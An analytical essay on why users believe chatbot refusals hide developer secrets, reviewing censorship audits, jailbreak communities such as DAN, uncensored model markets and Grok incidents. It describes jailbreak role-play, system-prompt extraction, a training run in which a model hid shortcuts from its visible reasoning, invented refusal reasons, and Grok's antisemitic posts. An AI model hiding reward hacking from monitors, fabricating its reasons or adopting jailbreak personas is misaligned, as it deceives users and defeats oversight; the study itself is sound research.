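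Published rules make refusals easier to check, because they commit the developer in advance. Suppose a developer promises in its rules that its chatbot will discuss complaints about the developer as freely as complaints about its rivals. Researchers can then ask the chatbot the same questions about several companies and count the refusals. If it refuses questions about its own developer far more often, the developer has broken its promise or failed to make the model keep it, whatever explanation it gives. To rely on the result, Dana would have to trust the researchers more than she trusts the company, or spend an evening asking some of the questions herself.

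## Audits of what models hold back

Audits of what models answer, refuse or leave out can show how accurate the suppressed-truth belief is about the models themselves. None of the audits described here measured what users think of a developer.

Developers restrict what models say about political subjects, often because a government requires it. They also openly keep models from giving dangerous details, such as instructions for making a weapon. Dana suspects that the company is hiding facts that would embarrass it. Researchers have documented political censorship in detail, but there is very little systematic evidence about whether companies make models hide embarrassing facts.

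### Political censorship in Chinese models

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each in about 100 separate conversations. Many of the questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that the government is known to suppress.

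When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent, and the highest of these rates came from a version of Llama 2 with "uncensored" in its name. Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "I do not know", so their count can include answers where the model simply lacked the information.

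The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models were not just weaker or more cautious in general. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu stress that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals.

The models also gave some false answers. When asked about Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the Chinese government imprisoned, one Chinese model described a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's models. Some of these errors may not be censorship, because models can also produce false answers when their training data covers a subject poorly. Either way, a user who gets past a refusal can't assume the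 next answer is true.

DeepSeek also refused to give travel advice about Mutianyu, a section of the Great Wall. Pan and Xu suggest that nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong may have caused the refusal. A tourist who took every refusal as a sign of a secret would suspect the government of hiding something there.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, distinguished censorship from general caution more neatly. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. The table shows how often newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, refused these requests in English.

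| | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user towards official channels. General caution can't explain the difference, because the activity was the same. The American models showed a smaller gap in the same direction, so Chinese rules probably aren't the whole explanation.

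The Chinese models refused 60 per cent of requests that involved mobilising people and 33 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to mobilise people even when the aim was to support the government. These refusals withhold help more than information, since how to organise a petition is widely known.

Counting refusals can also miss a lot of what models hold back. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, 23 per cent of the answers to political requests avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2 per cent in English.

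### Facts that a model has but does not give

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out before answering. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material censored in China. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II.

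R1 gave neither reasoning nor an answer on 12 of the 646 topics (1.9 per cent). On another 72 (about 11 per cent), the reasoning contained words from the topic but the final answer contained none of them. Neither happened with the 20 comparison topics. The problem was most common on topics about the legal system, politics and history, and never occurred on those about technology or the environment.

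Those 72 cases are good evidence that R1 often changed the subject, but not that it concealed 72 separate facts. The measure matches words, so reasoning that only repeated the name of a protest would count as being on topic, and an answer that discussed the protest in other words would count as suppression. Some of the cases may therefore not be what Dana imagines, a model that works out one thing and says another, even though they look like it.

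Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers about particular events often lacked words that appeared in V3's, such as "transparency" and "fact". On broader themes, R1 more often used words such as "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper. This is weaker evidence, because two models may word an answer differently without any censorship.

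*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models hold back what they know. The researchers asked two models from the Chinese Qwen3 family 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement. The models frequently stated falsehoods but occasionally answered correctly. The researchers conclude that the models know facts they were trained to suppress. Users who believe that a model is hiding the truth are therefore right on these subjects.

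The results don't show how common this is, because the researchers chose questions that one of the models tended to answer badly. To judge the answers, they compiled more than 1,500 facts from a model that doesn't censor these subjects and had another model check them. Ordinary users have no such list, so a user who received two conflicting answers would have to guess which one was the slip, and might well choose the one they expected.

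Nor does the finding carry over to every restriction. When researchers removed the safeguards from GPT-4o, its claims about conspiracy theories became less accurate.

A model can also be slanted when no one has suppressed anything it learned. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that commercial models describe China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* that researchers found this difference in GPT-4o and Claude Opus, whose American developers have no obvious reason to flatter Beijing. The slant probably comes from the training text, since state-controlled media supply much of what is available in Chinese. If so, a cleverly worded question would not get a more truthful answer, because the slant is part of what the model learned.

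### Restrictions outside China

Russian and American models, like Chinese ones, avoid some political subjects. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* tested 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel on questions about 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. The models refused in only 3.3 per cent of about 156,000 responses, but many of the refusals concerned people from the developer's own country. Two Russian models refused most often about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and Google's Gemini, with its default filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

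This pattern suggests that developers worry most about trouble from the government, courts or public in their own country. But some of the refusals may be harmless, since an answer like "I don't know this politician" could be counted as a refusal.

The researchers also looked for omissions, such as when one model left out an accusation that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned. Wenxiaoyan, from the Chinese company Baidu, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out information about them. The evidence for this is thin, because the models agreed on an accusation of a crime for only nine of the 57 figures born in China. Models that wrote shorter answers, including Claude, also tended to omit more, which may have nothing to do with censorship.

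*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repeats its tests every two weeks, whereas most audits record a single moment. The system gives models Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and asks them to repeat the text. In the summer of 2025, overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2 per cent for GPT-5 to 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. On sensitive Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused 30.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5 0.4 per cent.

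The user had just supplied the text, so none of these refusals could have kept a secret from them. The refusals show that a model can refuse because of a subject or a few alarming words, even when there is nothing to reveal.

The repeated tests also revealed changes that OpenAI had not announced. In the second half of August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, though each topic had only about ten articles, so the increase was only a handful of refusals. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two articles about abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication. GPT-4.1's refusals of articles on abortion rose soon afterwards. When Dai and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the main article on abortion 100 more times, it openly refused 88 times and avoided the task the other 12. It never refused an unrelated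 article on skilled workers.

The change on abortion was therefore probably real. It is not known whether OpenAI made a decision about abortion, or whether the Texas bill had anything to do with it. Detecting a new restriction through an audit is much easier than finding out who wanted it.

### Safeguards against conspiracy theories

*Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots were not most guarded about accusations against governments, which is evidence against the idea that developers use safeguards mainly to protect powerful people's secrets. In November 2024, the team, from Queensland University of Technology, asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories, as a curious person who had heard a rumour might. They counted Grok's ordinary mode and its joking "Fun Mode" as two chatbots.

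The chatbots were strictest about racist claims. They most often expressed disapproval when asked about the "Great Replacement", an alleged plot to replace white populations, or the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets. They were far less strict about the assassination of President Kennedy. FitzGerald writes in a summary of the study that every chatbot readily speculated about whether the CIA, the Mafia or others were involved.

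The chatbots freely discussed the idea of a CIA plot to kill a president, which would be one of the biggest secrets a government could have. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that companies concentrate on racism partly because a racist chatbot would cause a public backlash and cost them money. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the chatbots' answers and had no access to the companies' rules. If they are right, the safeguards protect a company's reputation without hiding any facts about it.

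Gemini gave stock refusals to 36 questions, especially on politics. It avoided, for example, the false claim that Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election. A suspicious user would see no difference between this refusal and a refusal to discuss a true claim.

### When developers announce what they withhold

Developers sometimes keep their models' discoveries from the public. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the American government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up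 plans for new security to 2027* that they are restricting access to the research.

The companies themselves announced that their AI models had found security weaknesses and that they had agreed with the government to keep the details secret. Out of context, this could sound like a conspiracy theory, but the public knows that the weaknesses exist, who found them and roughly why the details are secret. Publishing them could help attackers before other organisations have moved to newer standards.

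The announcement also gives users no reason to expect a chatbot to leak the methods. The models that found the weaknesses had not been released, and a public model could not have learned unpublished methods from its training text. If a user pressed a public model for the methods, it might well make something up. A capable model might conceivably find a weakness by itself, but experts could then check the mathematics without judging whether the model was being candid.

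When a model refuses to give dangerous details, the material is usually more ordinary, such as instructions already found in specialist books. The model may well have learned some of this, in which case the developer is holding back knowledge. But the user already knows what kind of knowledge it is, and the refusal is not evidence about the company's conduct.

### Facts that would embarrass the developer

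The audits described here did not systematically test what models say about their own developers' misconduct, so they do not measure how often a chatbot protects the company that made it, or how often there is misconduct to hide. This gap in the research is not evidence that such protection is rare.

Only a handful of separate cases remain. In one dialogue, a model said it was restricted from judging whether its company's conduct was legal. The filter on names such as Jonathan Turley's may have protected OpenAI from lawsuits, and Grok once had a hidden instruction that shielded its owner, Elon Musk, from certain criticism. These cases make it believable that developers sometimes use restrictions to protect themselves. But they involve legal judgements, a model's own false statements and published criticism. No model in these cases revealed a private fact about its developer that turned out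 to be true.

Comparing what chatbots say about lawsuits against their own developers and against rivals would help fill the gap. Researchers would need to count evasions and omissions as well as refusals, and to allow for some companies having faced more lawsuits than others.

Even a good audit of this kind could cover only known facts. Researchers need court records to score an answer about a lawsuit, and they would have nothing to compare an answer with if a company's sale of chat logs were secret. An audit could therefore show that Dana's chatbot avoids its developer's public scandals, but not whether it has information about a secret one.

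### What a model can know about its developer

A model can repeat what people have published about its developer, including news reports, court documents and the company's own announcements. It can also repeat its system prompt and anything the developer taught it in later training. Many chatbots can search the web for more recent public text. None of this gives the model access to the company's meetings, contracts or internal messages.

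As Dana might point out, the company's staff may well use the same model at work and show it confidential documents. But documents shown to the model in the staff's conversations would not reach Dana's unless the company trained the model on them or otherwise made them available to the public chatbot.

The reasons models give for refusing are also unreliable. Dai and colleagues found that about 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. The model gave this reason for not repeating a long article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but it had repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. The explanations seem to be plausible reasons for refusing rather than reports of the actual cause. This fits Blandfort and Pawar's finding that models were poor at predicting their own behaviour.

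Models do better when they judge a text they are given. Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored Qwen models to classify their own answers, and the models recognised false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did. In a similar test, Liu and colleagues had Chinese models classify political requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the models correctly classified 95 per cent of the requests for simple criticism as involving no organising. Yet the Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests for help criticising a government, although these involved no organising either.

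A model can have information that its usual answers don't reflect. It can recognise a false statement about the Tiananmen protests because its training text described them, but it has no comparable source for judging a statement about an unpublished contract.

The more optimistic research on self-knowledge has the same limit. Atkinson and colleagues found that some models could accurately report preferences they had learned in training. A model might likewise correctly report that it tends to avoid questions about its developer. That would be useful evidence of a restriction, but the model would still have no record of who at the company wanted it or what they hoped to hide.

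### Why visible reasoning is not a view behind the scenes

Many models now write out reasoning before they answer, and some chatbots let users read it or a summary of it. To someone like Dana, a line like "I must not mention the log sales" would be more convincing than any confession, because it would look like a private thought. The audit of DeepSeek partly supports that impression, since R1's reasoning sometimes covered subjects that its answers left out.

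A model generates its reasoning the same way it generates its answer, and training shapes both. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google describes a training run with a penalty for taking shortcuts, which are ways to score well without doing a task as intended. Google says it accidentally applied this penalty to the reasoning the model wrote.

Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen only the fall and thought the model had greatly improved. Training had penalised writing about shortcuts, and the model could avoid the penalty by leaving them out of its reasoning. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes there.

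This was a single training run, and it concerned the model's conduct during tasks, not facts about its developer. Still, it shows that reasoning can become less informative while looking just as complete. If a developer penalised every mention of an embarrassing subject, it might disappear from the reasoning but still affect the answers. Something like this may already happen with censored history. Qiu and colleagues found that R1's reasoning and answers on historical subjects matched closely, even though about a quarter of these prompts had triggered censorship. They suggest that the reasoning may have drifted away from the questions, as the answers did.

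A model's reasoning can also mention secrets it doesn't have. When Anthropic's researchers started a model's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to invent one. Dana's message, "We both know the company sells the logs", could have a similar effect. If the chatbot's reasoning then mentioned a duty to keep the sales quiet, the idea might have come from her.

Researchers can still learn a lot from visible reasoning, especially when they compare it with what a model does over many tasks. Dana has only one conversation and no access to the company's records. A suspicious line in the reasoning would give her a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, but finding nothing suspicious wouldn't show that the company had done nothing wrong.

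## What users and jailbreak communities say they are doing

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* reports a British survey that counted any attempt to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused as jailbreaking. That would include Dana, who only asked again in different words and would probably not call herself a jailbreaker. In the summer of 2024, the researchers surveyed 906 people who used chatbots at least once a week, and 231 of them, about one in four, had made such an attempt.

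Participants could give more than one reason. Exploring the chatbot's limits (129 people), entertainment (121) and wanting specific information (120) were about equally common. Someone looking for a hidden truth would most likely have chosen the last reason, so at most roughly 13 per cent of regular users were motivated by the belief that a company was suppressing the truth. The true share is probably far lower, because people can want specific information without thinking that a company is hiding it.

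The questionnaire listed only these three reasons and did not ask about secrets or distrust of the developer. Two people added their own reasons. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other said "I was doing nothing wrong" and thought the chatbot had misunderstood a request.

### What jailbreakers told interviewers

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models, most of them in their own time. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks, then asked each to suggest others. The participants included research scientists, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

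Most participants did it for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another challenged friends and family to make a model explain, among other things, how to raise the dead. People playing this game probably didn't expect true answers. Curiosity was also common, and one man could spend an hour or two on a question he hadn't meant to investigate. Some participants tested models for a living or hoped a company would hire them to do it. Others enjoyed the attention. One had posted ChatGPT's version of a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw it.

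In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), Alex Albert, a student who ran a website where people shared and rated jailbreaks, similarly compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game. Jenna Burrell, a researcher Metz interviewed, said jailbreaks can also give people a sense of control over new technology. As with the retrainable assistant Amanda, that sense of control might make some jailbreakers more comfortable with a model whose developer they dislike, even if they have no theory about secrets.

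Many of Inie and colleagues' participants were also worried about the harm AI could do. One, who clearly distrusted OpenAI, didn't want its chief executive, Sam Altman, to believe he could keep ever more powerful AI under control, and wanted the public to see how quickly the safeguards failed. His distrust of the company did not make him trust the model; he thought both were dangerous.

Inie and colleagues did not identify the suppressed-truth belief as a motive. The 265 tags they first used to label interview passages included "censorship", "secrecy" and "corporate motivations", so participants did touch on these subjects, but none of the three became a motive in the final analysis. The researchers mostly avoided reporting how many people held each view because they wanted to find the range of motives, not measure how common each was.

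Participants' most common metaphor for the model was a fortress with walls or guards to get past. A few described it as a captive or servant, which sounds closer to Dana's view, though two of the three examples are about mastering the captive rather than freeing it. Another participant described an "ethics layer" on top of the model, then corrected himself and said the developer had "baked" it in, which is close to Lin's point that safety training is not a lid on a neutral container.

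Many of these people also expected models to say false things, and exposing these was one of their goals. One liked to call prompts "spells" and models "demons" because the joke stopped him from taking the models too seriously.

### DAN and the language of liberation

The best-known jailbreak of this period began in December 2022, when a Reddit user had ChatGPT play "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", a character who was free of OpenAI's rules and could say what ChatGPT could not. By February 2023, users had reached version 5.0. According to *Elon Musk voice Concerning*, an issue of the internet culture newsletter Garbage Day, they wanted a character who would speak without a filter but not talk nonsense. They also suspected that OpenAI was watching their forum and blocking the versions that became popular.

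Some of their requests were trivial. ChatGPT refused to tell a dirty joke, while DAN told one about a tomato that turned red because it saw the salad dressing. But Garbage Day also noticed "a creeping desire" among AI enthusiasts to find objective truth in ChatGPT's answers, and a hope that jailbreaking would reveal it. This is very close to the suppressed-truth belief, though it is only one writer's impression.

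One Reddit user reported getting DAN to "admit" that it thinks the earth is flat. "Admit" may have been a joke, but taken literally, it implies that ChatGPT had believed this all along and kept quiet about it.

Keturakis (2026), in *The intersection of artificial stupidity, creativity and ethics*, closely read the stories that such jailbreaks tell. He chose typical examples from two online collections where users could rank the texts, and did not interview the people who wrote or used them. One text describes Khajiit, a model that everyone loved because it was free and helped people, until OpenAI changed its settings. According to the text, Khajiit must be free again for the good of all, and people must have information without restrictions. Other texts describe the model's liberation from slavery, or promise that it will become conscious once it sheds its inhibitions.

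Keturakis finds that these stories resemble conspiracy theories. They move quickly from a wrong to its consequences, skip the details and appeal to emotion. He also points out that the liberated character must obey the user in everything, so the model passes "from one slavery to another". Some texts try to excuse this by saying that granting human wishes is no burden to such a powerful AI. Someone who truly believed the model was a captive with its own knowledge would presumably want to hear what it chose to say.

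The stories are weak evidence of what their writers believe, because they are written to get past safeguards and a writer can use a liberation story just because it works. The rankings may likewise reflect how well a jailbreak works more than how many people believe its story. Keturakis reports that the largest group of jailbreak users simply enjoy going against the default settings.

The language of liberation has lasted much longer than DAN. *elder-plinius* (Downes, December 2025) recommended an interview with an anonymous jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator. It raised the question of whether safeguards censor the AI as well as its users. A safeguard can restrict users simply by withholding something they want, but saying that it censors *the AI* suggests the AI has something of its own to say. That makes it easier to take a jailbroken answer as the model's real opinion.

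People can also believe a chatbot has a hidden self without thinking that self is honest. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes a popular image of a chatbot as a tentacled monster in a smiley-face mask. The mask represents safety training, which hides toxic content. Someone who pictures a chatbot this way might trust it *less* after a jailbreak, whereas someone who pictures Khajiit might trust it more.

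### How a performance becomes a disclosure

A user who wants the truth from a character like DAN can easily end up reasoning in a circle. The user suspects that the company is hiding something and asks the model to play a character who reveals what companies hide. The model then writes what such a character would plausibly say, which tends to sound forbidden because repeating the official account would be out of character. The user compares this answer with ChatGPT's usual one and concludes that the difference is what the company was hiding.

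The flat-earth "admission" could have come about this way. A character who defies authority is likely to reject a fact that every authority accepts, so the request alone is enough to explain the answer. If the same user had asked for a loyal company spokesman, the model would probably have defended the company just as readily.

Metz gives a more ordinary example. Mark Riedl, a professor who studies AI, wanted ChatGPT to predict the winner of a college basketball tournament. "It just didn't want to tell me," he said. He eventually got it to name Gonzaga University, which did not win. Riedl was curious about possible bias and did not claim to have uncovered a secret. But a prediction coaxed out of a chatbot can easily sound like inside information, even though nobody could have known the winner.

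Keturakis gives a sillier example: a jailbreak got ChatGPT to explain in detail how to create a virus that would make mice turn people into pencils. The safeguards had failed, but no such virus exists, so the explanation was made up.

Keturakis compares jailbreaking to hypnosis, which some people in the late nineteenth century hoped would bring out information that a patient's normal state of mind blocked. Hypnosis proved unreliable because hypnotised people often described events that had never happened, and they obeyed because they did not want to disappoint the hypnotist. Sycophancy can have a similar result in a model. The comparison also shows how an honest person can be misled, since a hypnotist could suggest a story without meaning to and then mistake it for the patient's memory.

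*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) discusses people who use jailbreaks to expose social media accounts that a language model secretly runs. If an account that has been arguing about a war suddenly follows a stranger's irrelevant order, its behaviour suggests that a machine is writing the posts. Users can draw this conclusion without believing anything the model says, whereas with DAN they have to rely on what the character tells them. The evidence is imperfect, because a person could play along or fake a screenshot, and the paper's example is an unverified screenshot from Reddit.

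### Whom users hold responsible

Users can trust a model because they distrust its developer only if they see the two as separate. *The Siren Song of LLMs* suggests that many people can do this. Its 34 participants, most of them young, compared a manipulative reply with a neutral one in each of 11 scenarios and said who was responsible for the manipulation. The study did not measure their general distrust of developers.

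When a chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, 8 blamed the model, 2 blamed the user and 2 blamed nobody. When a chatbot gave academic references that looked invented, 13 blamed the model, 11 the company and 2 the user. The same people judged both scenarios, so at least 11 of the 22 who blamed the company for the false counsellor did not blame it for the references. Participants seem to have judged the company's responsibility case by case.

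Their explanations of the model differed too. Some thought it was trying to persuade them, while others said it was only predicting text. A third group accepted that it had no inner life but still described it as caring about them or feeling disappointed. A user in this group could know how a chatbot works and still feel that it had confided in them.

However, seeing the model as separate from its developer did not make participants trust it more. Those who blamed the model thought it was biased or inherently manipulative. Every scenario showed bad behaviour, so participants had little chance to blame the company for a refusal while crediting the model with honesty, as Dana does. A follow-up could add a scenario in which a chatbot admits something that embarrasses its developer.

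Users of role-play chatbots may divide responsibility differently. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about a platform where people use chatbots for intimate role-play and storytelling. It sorts those whom users hold responsible into the users themselves, the platform's developers and the people who create the characters, with no category for the model. The posts also discuss why people move to other platforms. Someone who leaves because a chatbot won't write a sex scene may strongly resent the developer without thinking that the character knows any secrets.

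Some users express distrust of AI developers in their own words. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) describes complaints about unclear or misleading privacy settings. One user said that an update to ChatGPT's policy had turned data sharing back on after they had opted out. But these users were complaining about how companies handle their data, and nothing in their complaints suggests that they expected the model to tell them the truth about it.

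### Products sold as "uncensored"

People no longer need to jailbreak a chatbot to get one with fewer restrictions. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original "uncensored" models uploaded to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, between January 2024 and early March 2026. Their makers took models with public weights and removed the refusals that developers had trained into them. Other people made 8,164 compressed copies. The counts are approximate because an AI system classified the uploads and nobody checked its accuracy.

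10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16 per cent each. A quarter of all the applications were explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or hacking. Some users of the general chatbots may be looking for suppressed truths, but these figures only describe what the software does.

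Venice.ai sells access to uncensored models alongside ordinary ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It commissioned a version of a model by the French developer Mistral and promoted it as "the most uncensored AI model yet". It reportedly refuses only 2.2 per cent of the time on a censorship test. Venice also offers tools for generating sexual images and an uncensored role-play model, which costs two and a half times as much per word of input as its general uncensored model. Much of this range has an obvious appeal to users who aren't looking for hidden facts.

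A model's refusal rate does not measure its accuracy. A model that confidently answered every question about Dana's imaginary zinc mine would have a refusal rate of zero. A customer who believes that developers make models hide the truth may still take "uncensored" to mean "honest", and the seller benefits without having to promise anything. Removing refusals brought out censored facts in DeepSeek-R1, but the altered GPT-4o was less accurate than the standard one.

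Other companies make the promise openly. In February 2023, the newsletter Garbage Day joked that within nine months a startup would promise the first "free speech" chatbot. That November, Elon Musk's company xAI introduced Grok, which Musk has promoted as "maximally truth-seeking". The slogan may attract people who distrust OpenAI or Google, but believing it requires trusting xAI, so this is not a case of users trusting a model more because they distrust its developer.

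Altered copies of public models come closer to showing how distrust of a developer could increase trust in its model. A user who distrusts Google might, because of that distrust, put more trust in a Google model once a stranger has removed its refusals, believing that it still contains Google's secrets. The user would also have to trust the stranger, who could have trained the model to express the stranger's own opinions. 10a Labs studied models and applications, not customers' beliefs, so it is unknown how many people reason this way.

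### What jailbreak communities cannot show

Reddit banned its forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak in December 2025, when it had more than 229,000 users, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). Joining the forum shows only an interest in the subject. Some members may have come for sexual stories, some to protect their own software and some to watch. People are more likely to post a striking answer than a dull one, so a reader of the forum would get an exaggerated idea of what jailbroken models say.

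The interviews have a similar bias. Inie and colleagues looked for the most visible jailbreakers when ChatGPT was new. Few of their participants were women, partly because only four of the twelve people they approached who weren't men agreed to take part. These participants may enjoy the technical challenge more than most users do.

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) compared conversations from jailbreak communities with those of general users and found that real jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary chats. The two groups may still have very different reasons for what they write.

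Jailbreak forums could also make the suppressed-truth belief look *rarer* than it is. Dana has no reason to visit one, because she thinks she had a frank conversation rather than a jailbreak. Regular jailbreakers have probably seen models play so many characters that they are less inclined to believe any of them. The belief may be more common on conspiracy forums, like the one where users discussed David Mayer, but their members are no more typical of chatbot users than jailbreakers are.

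A better approach would be to start with a representative sample, as the British survey did, and pick out the people who had pressed a chatbot for specific information. Researchers could ask them whether they believed the answer they finally got, and whether the earlier refusal had made it more convincing. They would also need to ask what these people had thought of the developer before the refusal, since the refusal itself may have caused their distrust.

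## Cases in which a chatbot seemed to speak against its developer

Jailbreakers usually have to ask a chatbot to play a character who defies its developer. In 2025, Grok seemed to defy its developer, xAI, with much less encouragement. Elon Musk owns both xAI and the social network X, where anyone can ask Grok a question in public. Some of Grok's replies criticised Musk or accused xAI of interfering with it. One reply revealed a real hidden instruction, but others were guesses.

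### The instruction that Grok disclosed

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that users soon shared replies in which it called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. In others, it put Donald Trump first among the people in the United States who deserved the death penalty. The article said that Grok "rebels against its right-wing creators". It also noted that the answers depended on the wording of the question and partly on chance, and that Grok sometimes defended Musk and Trump.

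People had less reason to share the replies that defended Musk. Suppose a chatbot criticises its owner in one reply out of twenty. If 10,000 people ask about the owner, about 500 will get a critical reply worth posting, and a reader who sees only those posts will think the chatbot usually criticises its owner.

On 23 February, users reported that someone had told Grok to hold back. They had asked it who spread the most misinformation and told it to share its "thought process". Grok disclosed an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

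A model can invent an instruction like this, but Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that it was real. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee*, reports Babuschkin saying that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, that xAI removed it once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin also said he was glad that xAI let users read Grok's system prompt. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt itself told Grok never to display it.

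This case supports the suppressed-truth belief better than any other described here. Someone at the company had told a model to withhold something, users got the model to reveal the instruction, and the company confirmed it. The model could reveal the instruction because the system prompt, unlike a contract in the company's files, was part of its input.

But the leaked instruction didn't show that Musk really was the biggest spreader of misinformation. Grok had no inside knowledge of that and was presumably drawing on public articles and posts. Users could easily have assumed that the sources were right because someone had tried to hide them.

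By 13 April, Grok had stopped naming Musk or Trump and said that the question was hard to settle. It kept to this position when The Decoder rephrased the question and asked follow-ups, which suggests that xAI had changed Grok's answer on purpose, though the article cites no confirmation from the company this time. The new answer may be more accurate, since it is hard to rank everyone on a huge social network by how much misinformation they spread, but someone who had followed the story in February would probably still suspect a cover-up.

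### How Grok explained itself

That spring, a user told Grok that Trump's supporters liked its answers less as it got smarter, and asked why. Grok replied that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right", but that its focus on truth could frustrate people who expected it to agree with them. The reply quickly went viral, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Has a Problem*.

The user's question already implied that Grok's intelligence was the reason for the disagreement. Grok's claim about its training may be true, but it could be an inference from the news, since Musk had publicly accused other chatbots of being "woke" and promised an alternative. Another reply described the training as "likely driven by" Musk's criticism and by demand from conservative users, which sounds more like an inference than a memory.

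Grok also denied that xAI had programmed it to spread conservative propaganda, and said the company aimed for neutrality. People who believed Grok's earlier statement because it embarrassed xAI had no good reason to dismiss this one. Gizmodo cites no evidence from inside the company for either statement.

In May, Grok began mentioning an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about subjects such as baseball and taxes. xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, and promised to publish Grok's prompts from then on. The same month, Grok said it was "skeptical" of the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust, because people can manipulate numbers for political reasons. This answer sounded as independent of official accounts as Grok's earlier criticism of Musk, but it cast doubt on a thoroughly documented fact.

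In early July, xAI told Grok to treat opinions from the media as biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if there was good evidence for them. Days later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about a user's surname. When people criticised these posts, it replied with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*. xAI removed the instruction about politically incorrect claims.

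In the spring, Grok presented itself as a truth-teller when it debunked vaccine myths, and in July it did so again when it spread antisemitic lies. Because it described both kinds of claim as uncomfortable truths, the description didn't help users tell them apart. Such talk is also poor evidence that a model has escaped its developer's control, since the July posts followed an instruction to be less cautious. Users also played a part. NPR describes neo-Nazi accounts that goaded Grok into saying worse things, and Musk said that Grok had been "too eager to please".

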